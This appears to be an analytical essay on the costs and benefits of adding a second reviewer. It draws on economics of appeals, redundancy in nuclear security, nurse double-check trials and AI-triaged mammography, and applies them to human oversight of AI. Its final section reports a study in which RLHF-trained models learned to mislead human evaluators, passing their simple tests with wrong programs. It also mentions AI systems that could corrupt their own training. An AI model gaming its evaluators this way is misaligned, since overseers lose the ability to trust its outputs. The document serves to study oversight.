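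A manager might expect a checker who ordinarily catches 80% of bad outputs to catch 80% of those that have already fooled one person, as in the 80% row. At a loss of $2,500 per bad output, that manager would buy a check that loses money. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, describe a similar belief among some programme managers, who assume that a backup component halves the chance of failure. They write that a backup usually helps, but that components rarely fail independently and even a copy of an existing design costs something.

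Each further check has fewer errors left to find. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses a theorem that unreliable components can form a completely reliable system if there are infinitely many of them, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

Choosing which cases to check can matter more than improving the checker. Checking a random tenth of the outputs doesn't change the break-even loss, because it catches a tenth as many errors at a tenth of the cost. Checking the riskiest tenth lowers the break-even loss from $3,750 to $500. This calculation leaves out the added value of a random sample that exposes a recurring fault.

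The loss per bad case should include harm to people outside the organisation. A company that counts only its own refunds might put the loss at $1,000 and reject the check, even though each bad case costs its customers another $9,000.

### Two approvals stop more good projects too

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines the errors of the people in it. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any of several units can approve a project alone, so one unit may accept a project that another has rejected. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are unrelated.

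| Structure | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Hierarchy: both of two reviewers must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Polyarchy: either of two reviewers can approve | 99% | 36% |

Requiring a second reviewer's approval after the first cuts the number of bad projects approved by four-fifths and the number of good ones by a tenth. This is well worth it if half of the proposals are bad. Out of 10,000 proposals, the second reviewer stops 800 more bad projects and 450 more good ones. But if only 1% are bad, the second reviewer stops 16 more bad projects and 891 more good ones. The organisation would then be better off without the second reviewer, even an unpaid one, unless a bad project does at least about 56 times as much harm as the loss of a good one.

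Most AI outputs that reach a human reviewer are probably fine, so false alarms deserve more attention than they usually get in oversight plans. In the $2 example, the second check stops about 12 good outputs for every bad one it catches. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the cost of evaluation to their analysis and calculated the best number of reviewers for each structure and the level of agreement a committee should require.

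### Letting the losing party call for the check

Courts avoid much of this cost by rehearing a case only when somebody objects. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains that appeals make use of what the losing party knows, since someone who lost a case often has a fair idea whether the judge made a mistake. If mainly the victims of mistakes appeal, the higher court hears few cases, and many of them contain errors. Appeals can then reduce mistakes more cheaply than better trials, which would require extra spending on every case.

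An appeal has to be priced so that people who lost through an error will appeal and people who lost fairly won't. Suppose an appeal is worth $5,000 on average to someone who lost through an error and $500 to someone who lost fairly. If appealing costs $200, both will appeal. A $1,000 fee raises the cost to $1,200, and only the first will. If appealing costs $8,000, neither will, but a $5,000 subsidy lowers the cost to $3,000, which again only the first will pay.

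Checking only the outputs that people complain about can cost far less. If all 20 people harmed by the reviewer's misses in the $2 example complained, and nobody else did, the second check would examine 20 outputs instead of 10,000. It would cost $40 instead of $20,000 and still catch eight errors, provided the complaints arrived in time to undo the harm.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only victims of error appeal, a judge who realises this can reverse every decision without reviewing the case. Once losers expect this, all of them will appeal, and an appeal no longer indicates an error. Shavell had proposed that procedural rules forbid judges to reason this way, but Schwartz answered that a judge deciding an appeal would still have a motive to do so. He also objected that Shavell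 let losers decide whether to appeal but took the cases that reach trial as given, which understates what improving trial courts could achieve.

Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, defended the assumption as a description of real judges. The civil procedure teachers he consulted agreed that citing the appeal itself as a reason for a ruling would look unseemly and might even be grounds for reversal. He also pointed out that trial judges who drew conclusions from the mere fact that somebody had sued could still get the damages wrong.

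Shavell's answer works well for judges who must publish their reasons, but it is less convincing for a reviewer who clicks "uphold" or "overturn" without explaining why. Hiding the appealed cases among randomly chosen ones would remove the temptation.

#### A quick look before a full review

Losing litigants can't be sure an appeal will succeed, and a full review may be expensive. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) considers a cheaper preliminary review in which the court decides whether to hear the appeal. In its example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows that the chance of reversal is either 90% or 10%.

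If a case starts with a 50% chance of winning, there is an even chance that the preliminary review is favorable. A favorable review leads to a full appeal worth 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000 = $125,000, while an unfavorable one ends the case. Starting with the $20,000 review is worth 0.5 × $125,000 − $20,000 = $42,500. Going straight to a full appeal is worth only 0.5 × $250,000 − $100,000 = $25,000.

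| Initial chance of reversal | Net value of preliminary review | Net value of direct appeal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$12,188 | −$62,500 | No review |
| 30% | $11,250 | −$25,000 | Preliminary review |
| 50% | $42,500 | $25,000 | Preliminary review |
| 80% | $89,375 | $100,000 | Direct appeal |

A quick look is the best choice only between about 23% and 69%. Below that range, good news is too unlikely to justify even a quick look. Above it, the quick look will probably lead to a full appeal anyway, so it wastes $20,000.

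Shavell would let appellants choose between the two routes, because they know their own chances best. But if an appellant pays only $40,000 of the $100,000 cost and would gain the full $250,000 from a reversal, a direct appeal is worth bringing at any chance of success above 16%, while for society it is worth the cost only above 40%. A court that cares too much about its own workload has the opposite bias and will refuse appeals that deserve a hearing.

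AI oversight could use the same two steps, with a cheap automated screen that decides which complaints a person reads in full. But Shavell's calculation depends on a well-informed preliminary review, and a screen built on the same model as the original reviewer may return "bad news" on precisely the justified complaints.

### How the prospect of review changes the first decision

The possibility of review can improve decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a judge who knows the right decision but would prefer another. Suppose the correct award is $100,000, the judge would like to award $150,000, and an appeal costs each side $10,000. The defendant will appeal any award above $110,000, because the saving would exceed the cost of the appeal. The judge anticipates this and awards $110,000. The threat of appeal has removed $40,000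 of the $50,000 error, and no appeal takes place.

Random audits can also discipline the judge, but someone has to carry them out. Suppose the judge values the freedom to choose at $1,000, and an audit that finds a wrong decision takes away that benefit and imposes a $9,000 penalty. The judge will decide correctly if the chance of an audit exceeds 10%, since 0.9 × $1,000 = 0.1 × $9,000. If each audit costs $200, the scheme costs at least $20 per decision. But a strong enough audit threat produces the correct award of $100,000, while the threat of appeal leaves the judge $10,000 of leeway. Shavell concludes that either method can be better. Appeals also lose some of their advantage when judges can't predict who will appeal, because some appeals then go ahead and may cost more than the better decisions are worth.

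The threat of an appeal works much less well when only one side can bring one. Shavell's examples include applicants for social security benefits and employees who want a promotion. An applicant who is wrongly denied a benefit may appeal, but one who wrongly receives it won't. Many AI sign-offs have the same structure. An engineer will object if a reviewer wrongly blocks their AI agent but not if the reviewer wrongly lets it continue, and the people the agent might harm don't know about the decision. Appeals therefore push the reviewer towards approving too much.

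A threat can also do only so much to prevent honest mistakes. Shavell's judge errs on purpose and can choose to stop. A reviewer who fails to notice a flaw can improve only by working harder, and the threat may lead some reviewers to work less hard.

#### When a second check reduces effort

Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, model a judge who decides how much effort to put into a criminal case. The judge dislikes errors for the harm they do and also dislikes being reversed. Let αh be how much an uncorrected error bothers the judge, z how much a reversal does, and q the chance that the higher court corrects an error. Without appeals, an error costs the judge αh. With them, it costs

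(1 − q)αh + qz.

Suppose αh is 10 and q is 40%. For a judge who hates being reversed, with z at 20, appeals raise the cost of an error from 10 to 14 and encourage more effort. For a judge who cares about the outcome but hardly minds a reversal, with z at 2, the cost falls to 6.8, so this judge has less reason to be careful because somebody else may fix the mistake. Contrary to what a manager might expect, a reviewer who cares about the outcome is therefore more likely to relax than one who mainly fears being reversed.

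Appeals do not always reduce the trial judge's effort. Chopard and colleagues also account for the effect of errors on crime, since people are more likely to offend if courts often acquit the guilty. This effect can strengthen or weaken the judge's motive to make an effort. They conclude that appeals may increase the total number of errors, and that better trial judges, or more of them on each case, could be preferable even if they cost more.

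The cost condition shows how much the first reviewer can relax before the second check stops paying for itself. In the $2 example, the second check lets through 60% of the first reviewer's misses. If the first reviewer relaxes and the miss rate rises from 20% to a third, as many bad outputs get through as before the organisation added the check. At a loss of $10,000 per bad output, the check stops paying for itself sooner, when the miss rate passes about 28%. Several experiments have measured whether real checkers relax this much.

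### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, and identified three ways an added layer of protection can backfire.

Adding a component may also add a new way for the whole system to fail. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) illustrates this with aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the loss of the first, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one engine, and on a given flight each engine has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fire. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 101 in 10,000. A second engine lowers it to about 3 in 10,000, a third brings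 no improvement, and a fourth raises it to about 4 in 10,000.

A guard added for security could instead help the attackers. In one database of guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of insider thefts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. An extra reviewer at an AI company likewise needs access to transcripts or tools, or the power to reverse decisions, and could misuse or lose control of any of these.

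Sagan calls the second danger *social shirking*, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. This resembles the case of the relaxing judge, except that all the guards can shirk at once. The third is *overcompensation*, in which an organisation that feels better protected takes bigger risks. A company might, for example, give an AI agent wider permissions because two people now review its work.

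Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another but showed how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the assumed strength of the effect. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying everybody's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard instead. If any one guard can stop an attack and they otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force as a whole performs as follows:

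| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |

Bunn considered the multiplying versions more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and experienced managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He added that a larger force can counter some of the dangers Sagan described. It has enough people for a two-person rule, one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five, and guards who think they can win are less likely to run away.

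Other specialists doubted how far the theory applied. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought the pitfalls were overstated. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, insider threats could make extra guards counterproductive and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone did not backfire. He built Sagan's mechanisms into the simulation, so it can show only what would follow if they exist. In a panel discussion published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan described his exchange with Bunn as more theoretical and said it had made them both realise that they lacked good empirical work.

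In all three versions of the shirking model, a second guard improves security. Sagan's argument is therefore a better reason to measure the effect of a fourth or fifth reviewer than to refuse a second.

### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop both RLHF and debate, describes a setting in which no individual decision needs much protection. His post *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over a long period. He uses the definition to isolate a research problem, how to find a good training objective, rather than to recommend a number of reviewers. But his reasoning also gives the best theoretical case for a single review. It has four premises:

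1. No single decision can do much damage. Call the most that one decision can cost ρ.
2. Developers can retrain the system before the damage adds up. Call the number of decisions that go out before training catches up k. This premise excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.
3. The training signal correctly scores how good each decision was.
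4. The system learns from that signal about as efficiently as theory predicts for simpler models.

If all four hold, then over T decisions the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, is at most roughly ρk√T. Because this limit grows with the square root of T, the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls as T grows. Suppose a decision can cost at most $10 and 100 decisions go out before training catches up. Ignoring a constant factor, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but it adapts before the cost becomes serious, so developers don't need to anticipate every unusual case.

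Christiano can't prove the fourth premise for neural networks, because the mathematical guarantee covers only *convex* problems, in which a learner that keeps improving can't get stuck at a poor solution. He expects something similar for neural networks but would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. The third premise is a larger assumption. He concedes that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, because some consequences take years to appear, and settles for a system that does as well as can be expected given what is known now.

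#### An irreversible action

The first premise fails if, for example, an AI agent asks permission to delete a company's only copy of its customer records and a mistake would cost $100 million. Replacing $10 with $100 million in the formula raises the permitted shortfall over a million decisions to $10 trillion, so the guarantee is worthless. Retraining would teach the agent not to repeat the mistake, but it wouldn't recover the records.

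If one such request in 10,000 is bad, the first reviewer misses 20% of the bad ones, and a second check catches 40% of those misses, then the second check saves an average of $800 per request, so the company should be willing to pay almost anything a second reviewer would normally charge. The company also has to leave time for the check to work, for example by holding each approved deletion for 24 hours.

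#### Slow drift that reviewers share

Christiano warns that even in a world with so many safeguards that nothing important can change quickly, "the situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

Suppose a lending system recommends slightly larger loans after each weekly update, and reviewers compare each version with the previous week's. They approve each 0.5% increase because it looks harmless. After 100 updates, the loans are 65% larger. Every decision was minor and the developers retrained on schedule, so the first two premises hold. The third fails because the system learns from reviewers who accept each small increase.

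An organisation can keep up with errors only if somebody recognises them. If 20 new errors appear each week and the organisation then fixes half of all outstanding ones, the backlog settles at 20. If reviewers don't recognise the errors, the backlog passes 1,000 within a year. A second reviewer would not help if both compare each update with last week's version. An annual comparison with the original version, or with the share of borrowers who default, would reveal the drift and take very little work.

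### Conditions for a single review

In theory, one review is enough when three conditions hold. A missed error, including any repeats before somebody stops it, must cost less than the break-even loss of the best second check available. The harm must be reversible. Errors must also come to light without relying on the reviewer's judgement, and soon enough for corrections to keep pace with new errors. An AI system that labels holiday photographs easily meets these conditions, because users notice a wrong label and can change it. A system that approves small refunds may not, even though each mistake is cheap and the company can recover the money, because customers who receive too much have little reason to report it.

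A single review can still be unsafe when a second check fails the cost condition. Suppose a bad output does $10,000 of harm, and the only available second check catches 10% of the first reviewer's misses. It saves $20,000 per 10,000 outputs and costs $30,000, so the organisation shouldn't buy it. Without it, the first reviewer's 20 misses still do $200,000 of harm. Halving the miss rate would save $100,000, so the organisation could spend up to $10 per output on more time, better evidence or a more skilled reviewer.

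## Experiments with people who check each other's work

Shared blind spots and the kind of shirking psychologists call *social loafing* can both make a second reviewer less useful than the product rule predicts. Hospitals are a good place to measure both effects, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The two nurses give one joint sign-off, but the number of extra errors they find compared with a single nurse still indicates how much a second person helps.

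### A trial of independent double-checks

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) summarises a randomised trial that she and her colleagues published in March 2026. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with a pair of nurses. In one condition a single nurse checked each dose, and in the other both nurses separately checked the "five rights" (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time). The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and planted errors in the sets of medicines. Over 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect an error.

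Single checkers found 66.3% of the errors and pairs found 77.7%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. Since a single checker missed 33.7%, two nurses whose misses were unrelated would both miss 0.337² = 11.4% of the errors and find 88.6%, a gain of 22.3 points. The second nurse therefore added about half of the expected gain. The researchers' adjusted estimate is lower, at 11% of the single checkers' rate, or about seven points, which is a third of the expected gain.

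Results differed sharply between experienced nurses and early-career nurses, who had less than five years of clinical experience:

| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by a pair | Product rule's prediction for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Early-career | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced nurses got about four-fifths of the predicted gain, and early-career nurses got none. The six-point drop in the bottom row could be chance, but the gap between 67.0% and 92.7% is much too large to be. Lack of skill doesn't explain the gap, because early-career nurses found more errors than experienced nurses when each worked alone.

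Reduced effort is part of the explanation. The researchers compared how well nurses detected errors alone and as the first checker in a pair, when they knew a colleague would check next. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. Westbrook reports that nurses in general were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. This must refer to each nurse's own detections, since the pairs together found more errors than nurses working alone.

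The 10% figure gives a rough split of the shortfall. If both nurses in a pair found 10% fewer errors than they would alone, each would find 59.7%, and the pair would find 83.7% if their misses were unrelated. Reduced effort would therefore account for about five of the 11 missing percentage points. The other six would come from errors that both nurses found hard, or from second checkers who relaxed even more than the first ones did. The comparison covered only first checkers, so it can't separate these two causes. The difference matters to hospitals because making each nurse accountable might stop loafing but wouldn't help with an error that neither nurse can recognise.

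### What nurses do on real wards

Independent double-checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that they couldn't do them on a busy ward. Westbrook's team had already found that these checks were rare. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and described the procedure step by step with a flow chart.

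Nurses completed a double-check for 93.5% of the doses that required one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the required number, were independent. Nearly all the rest were *primed checks*, in which the second nurse had seen or heard some of the first nurse's answer, such as the name of the drug, before checking. The hospital's written policy would have passed the own-evidence test, but almost none of the checks on the wards met it.

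A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed a required double-check and 71 per 100 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. The rates are high because the researchers counted almost any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 35% lower to 21% higher, partly because only 231 of these doses lacked a complete check. The study found no measurable benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

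Double-checking had a better result for another 1,577 doses, where policy let nurses decide whether to do it. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, although these checks were hardly ever independent either. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they had a specific doubt, which gave the second nurse something to look for. Nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful anyway. In either case, a voluntary check, like escalation, misses mistakes that people make confidently.

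Better training may not make the checks independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some also thought the risk was too low to justify a check. The reviewers recommend redesigning the work and requiring double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations.

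In the Sydney study, a second check took the checking nurse 6.4 minutes on average. The researchers estimated that this adds up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring the checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, in which a children's intensive care unit in the United States dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase in the study, which covered 4,417 children over 40 months. This is encouraging, but the study compared a single unit before and after the change, so other improvements could have hidden some harm.

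### How strong is the case against double-checking?

Researchers disagreed about the evidence well before the 2026 trial. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), by Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of those three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

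The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, replied within two months in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. ISMP pointed out that only seven of the 13 studies had tested whether double-checking reduced errors, and that all seven had found fewer errors with it. If double-checking had no effect and each study were equally likely to find more or fewer errors, the chance of all seven finding fewer would be below 1%.

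That is a fair point, but it assumes the studies' flaws would push their results in different directions. Most of the studies were small or of poor quality, and some relied on staff to report their own errors. A hospital that introduces double-checking alongside other safety measures will see errors fall whether or not the second check helps. The seven results are a reason to expect some benefit, but they don't establish how large it is.

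The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. ISMP recommends a few independent checks at the points where a mistake would be most dangerous, not a check of every high-risk drug, and it prefers barcode scanning and automatic blocks where a hospital can use them. The 2026 trial partly supports this position, because independent checks helped experienced nurses. It also suggests that independence alone isn't enough, since early-career nurses gained nothing from the same procedure.

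ISMP's reply also describes how a second check can do harm. In one simulation with intensive care and emergency nurses, some inexperienced nurses correctly suspected an error, but a more experienced colleague talked them out of it. Pairs still did better than single checkers overall. A scheme that lets the second person overrule the first should count the errors missed this way as well as the additional errors caught.

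### Pairs who monitor automation

People who monitor machines are closer to the reviewers in AI oversight. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 people three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One was to monitor an automated system that diagnosed problems and proposed actions. Participants could accept a diagnosis or click to check it against the underlying data, such as temperature and pressure. Half of them thought they were working alone. The others had a partner at a separate workstation and knew that only the pair's combined performance counted.

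The software recorded every click, so the experiment measured effort directly. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than people working alone.

This experiment separates reduced effort from overlapping choices more cleanly than the nurse trial. Working with a partner lowered each person's coverage from 78% to 59%, a somewhat larger drop than the 15 points in Sagan's illustration with guards. Had both partners stayed at 78% and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137 of the 144. At 59%, independent choices would have covered about 119. Partners actually covered slightly more than that, 125, so they did not concentrate on the same diagnoses, and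 the whole shortfall from 137 came from reduced effort. The experiment measured whether people looked, but it couldn't measure whether they would have recognised a fault because the automation never failed.

Two later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included automation failures and tested individual feedback as a remedy. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Other pairs expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. Their members checked about as carefully as people working alone, and together they found more failures. Any organisation that records each reviewer's decision can easily provide such feedback.

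#### Hiding the first inspector's answer

In those experiments, both partners worked at the same time. Usually, though, the second check comes after the first, so the second person may see what the first decided. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) compared sequential checks with and without that information, in experiments with about 60 people each. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare letter E hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Their computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined the results afterwards.

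When second inspectors couldn't see the first inspector's marks, pairs found 70.9% of the letters and people working alone found 39.8%. The pairs did better than the 64% or so that the product rule predicts from the solo results, but that doesn't mean they had complementary strengths. People who believed they had a partner didn't loaf. Individually, they found slightly more letters than people working alone, 50% in first position and 46% in second, though the difference could be chance. At those rates, a pair with unrelated misses would find about 73%, so the pairs' misses overlapped a little.

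The nurses may have loafed when Cymek's inspectors did not because nurses know their colleagues and may have good reasons to rely on them. The inspectors were strangers with equal experience who worked behind partitions, so they had no reason to trust or defer to each other. The task may matter too, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake about a letter at a random place in noise than about a plausible wrong dose.

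In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and then to miss all nine remaining letters. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. But they missed 66% of the letters that the scripted partner missed (their conditional miss rate), almost the same as the 64% that solo inspectors missed in those images (the ordinary miss rate). Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms.

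A primed check can therefore still be useful. But in Cymek's earlier experiments, people who did quality control alongside two other tasks cut their effort sharply and caught fewer defects when they could see a reliable first checker's ratings. They didn't loaf when they couldn't see the ratings. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may make people more tempted to rely on a partner, but the experiments differed in other ways too. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed a modest effect.

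### Choosing which mammograms need two readers

Many European countries have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only a few women in every thousand have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reading. An AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans that scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

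*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The detection rates in the table come from the trial's earlier results, as given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

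| Measure | AI chooses one or two readers | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI-supported group. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the share of scans that went to a single reader as about 90%. At that share, the average scan needs 1.1 readings instead of two, so we would expect a reduction of about this size.

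The 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be chance. The trial tested whether AI support was at most 20% worse, and the confidence interval ran from 35% better to 18% worse, so it passed by a small margin. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from screening, which found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden for longer than the follow-up period. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

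For oversight, the most important result is that screening did not get worse when nine in ten scans no longer had a second radiologist. Reviewing everything twice can waste most of the second reviewer's effort, as the calculation for the riskiest tenth of outputs suggested. But the trial doesn't show that one radiologist alone is enough for a low-risk scan, because the AI acted as a second reader of every scan as well as choosing which ones needed another person. The trial also can't separate the benefit of choosing the right scans from the benefit of the AI's marks.

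Another design uses the AI only as a later check. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even when both readers had cleared it. This found more cancers than ordinary double reading. The same article reports that Transpara, the software used in MASAI, correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. These are mostly cancers that human readers had passed, which suggests that the software's conditional miss rate is about 50%. The check's value also depends on how many healthy women it would recall.

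A bolder proposal removes the human reader from most scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the scans that an AI rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read, and screening would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it originally found. The AI's low score would then be the sign-off, and nobody would check it until symptoms appeared. MASAI kept at least one radiologist for every scan, so it can't show whether removing them would be safe. England began a larger trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

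### How far the results carry over to AI output

Calculating a conditional miss rate requires a complete list of misses, which researchers can get only from a simulation, where they plant the errors themselves. But planted errors are usually far more common than real ones. The nurses had more than one chance to find an error for every two doses, and a tenth of Cymek's images contained a target, compared with three to five cancers per 1,000 real screenings. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so someone reviewing AI outputs may well do worse than the nurses did if only 1% of the outputs are bad.

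Airport security partly solves this problem by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images that screeners see. Planted errors could likewise keep reviewers of AI work alert and give each reviewer an individual score. Individual scores were enough to stop the loafing among people who monitored automation.

Observation is the only one of the three methods that can show whether people follow the procedure in situations researchers haven't arranged. It is weak evidence of what a check achieves, because the cases people choose to check differ from those they don't. For AI review, observation could take little effort. The software can record whether a second reviewer opened the first one's verdict before entering their own, so a company can learn how many of its checks are independent without sending observers. The software can also hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has finished,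 which two nurses in a crowded medication room can't easily do.

A randomised trial in real use can measure both a procedure's benefits and its drawbacks. MASAI needed over 100,000 women and up to two years of follow-up because missed cancers are rare and take time to appear. AI companies handle enough outputs to run much larger trials quickly, but they need an equivalent of the interval cancer, a later event that reveals a miss regardless of who approved the output. A program crash is one such event, but a slightly misleading summary of a legal document may never lead to one.

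Checking AI output is probably harder than the hospital results suggest. RLHF can preserve the errors that raters miss, whereas a tumour doesn't become harder to see because radiologists overlooked the last one. The AI that sorted the Swedish mammograms also didn't cause the cancers. If a company uses similar models to write an answer and to rate its risk, the worst answers may get the lowest risk scores and the least human attention. A low score may also make the people who do check an answer less careful. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the term "algorithmic loafing" for accepting a machine's recommendation without engaging with it. In MASAI, the radiologists who read low-risk scans alone could see the score and screening still did well, but they were specialists looking for a disease they knew, and the score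 was usually right.

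## Experiments on whether a second reviewer of AI output catches the first one's misses

People who check AI answers under a time limit can miss far more errors than the nurses did, and training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, 35 freelancers each had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten computing students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Both groups judged output from before and after this training (RLHF) without knowing which they were seeing.

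| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general-purpose reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These miss rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. RLHF barely improved the models at either task, yet the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

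In a pilot for the programming experiment, students mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. After training, the model produced wrong programs that were harder to read and passed every test the students devised. A second student with the same testing habits would probably approve those programs too.

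Two correlations suggest how much the students' mistakes overlapped. Their verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were all that two students' verdicts had in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.24 (0.49²), so the students evidently shared other reasons for approving or rejecting a program. These figures don't give a conditional miss rate, but they suggest that a second human reviewer's misses would not be independent of the first's.

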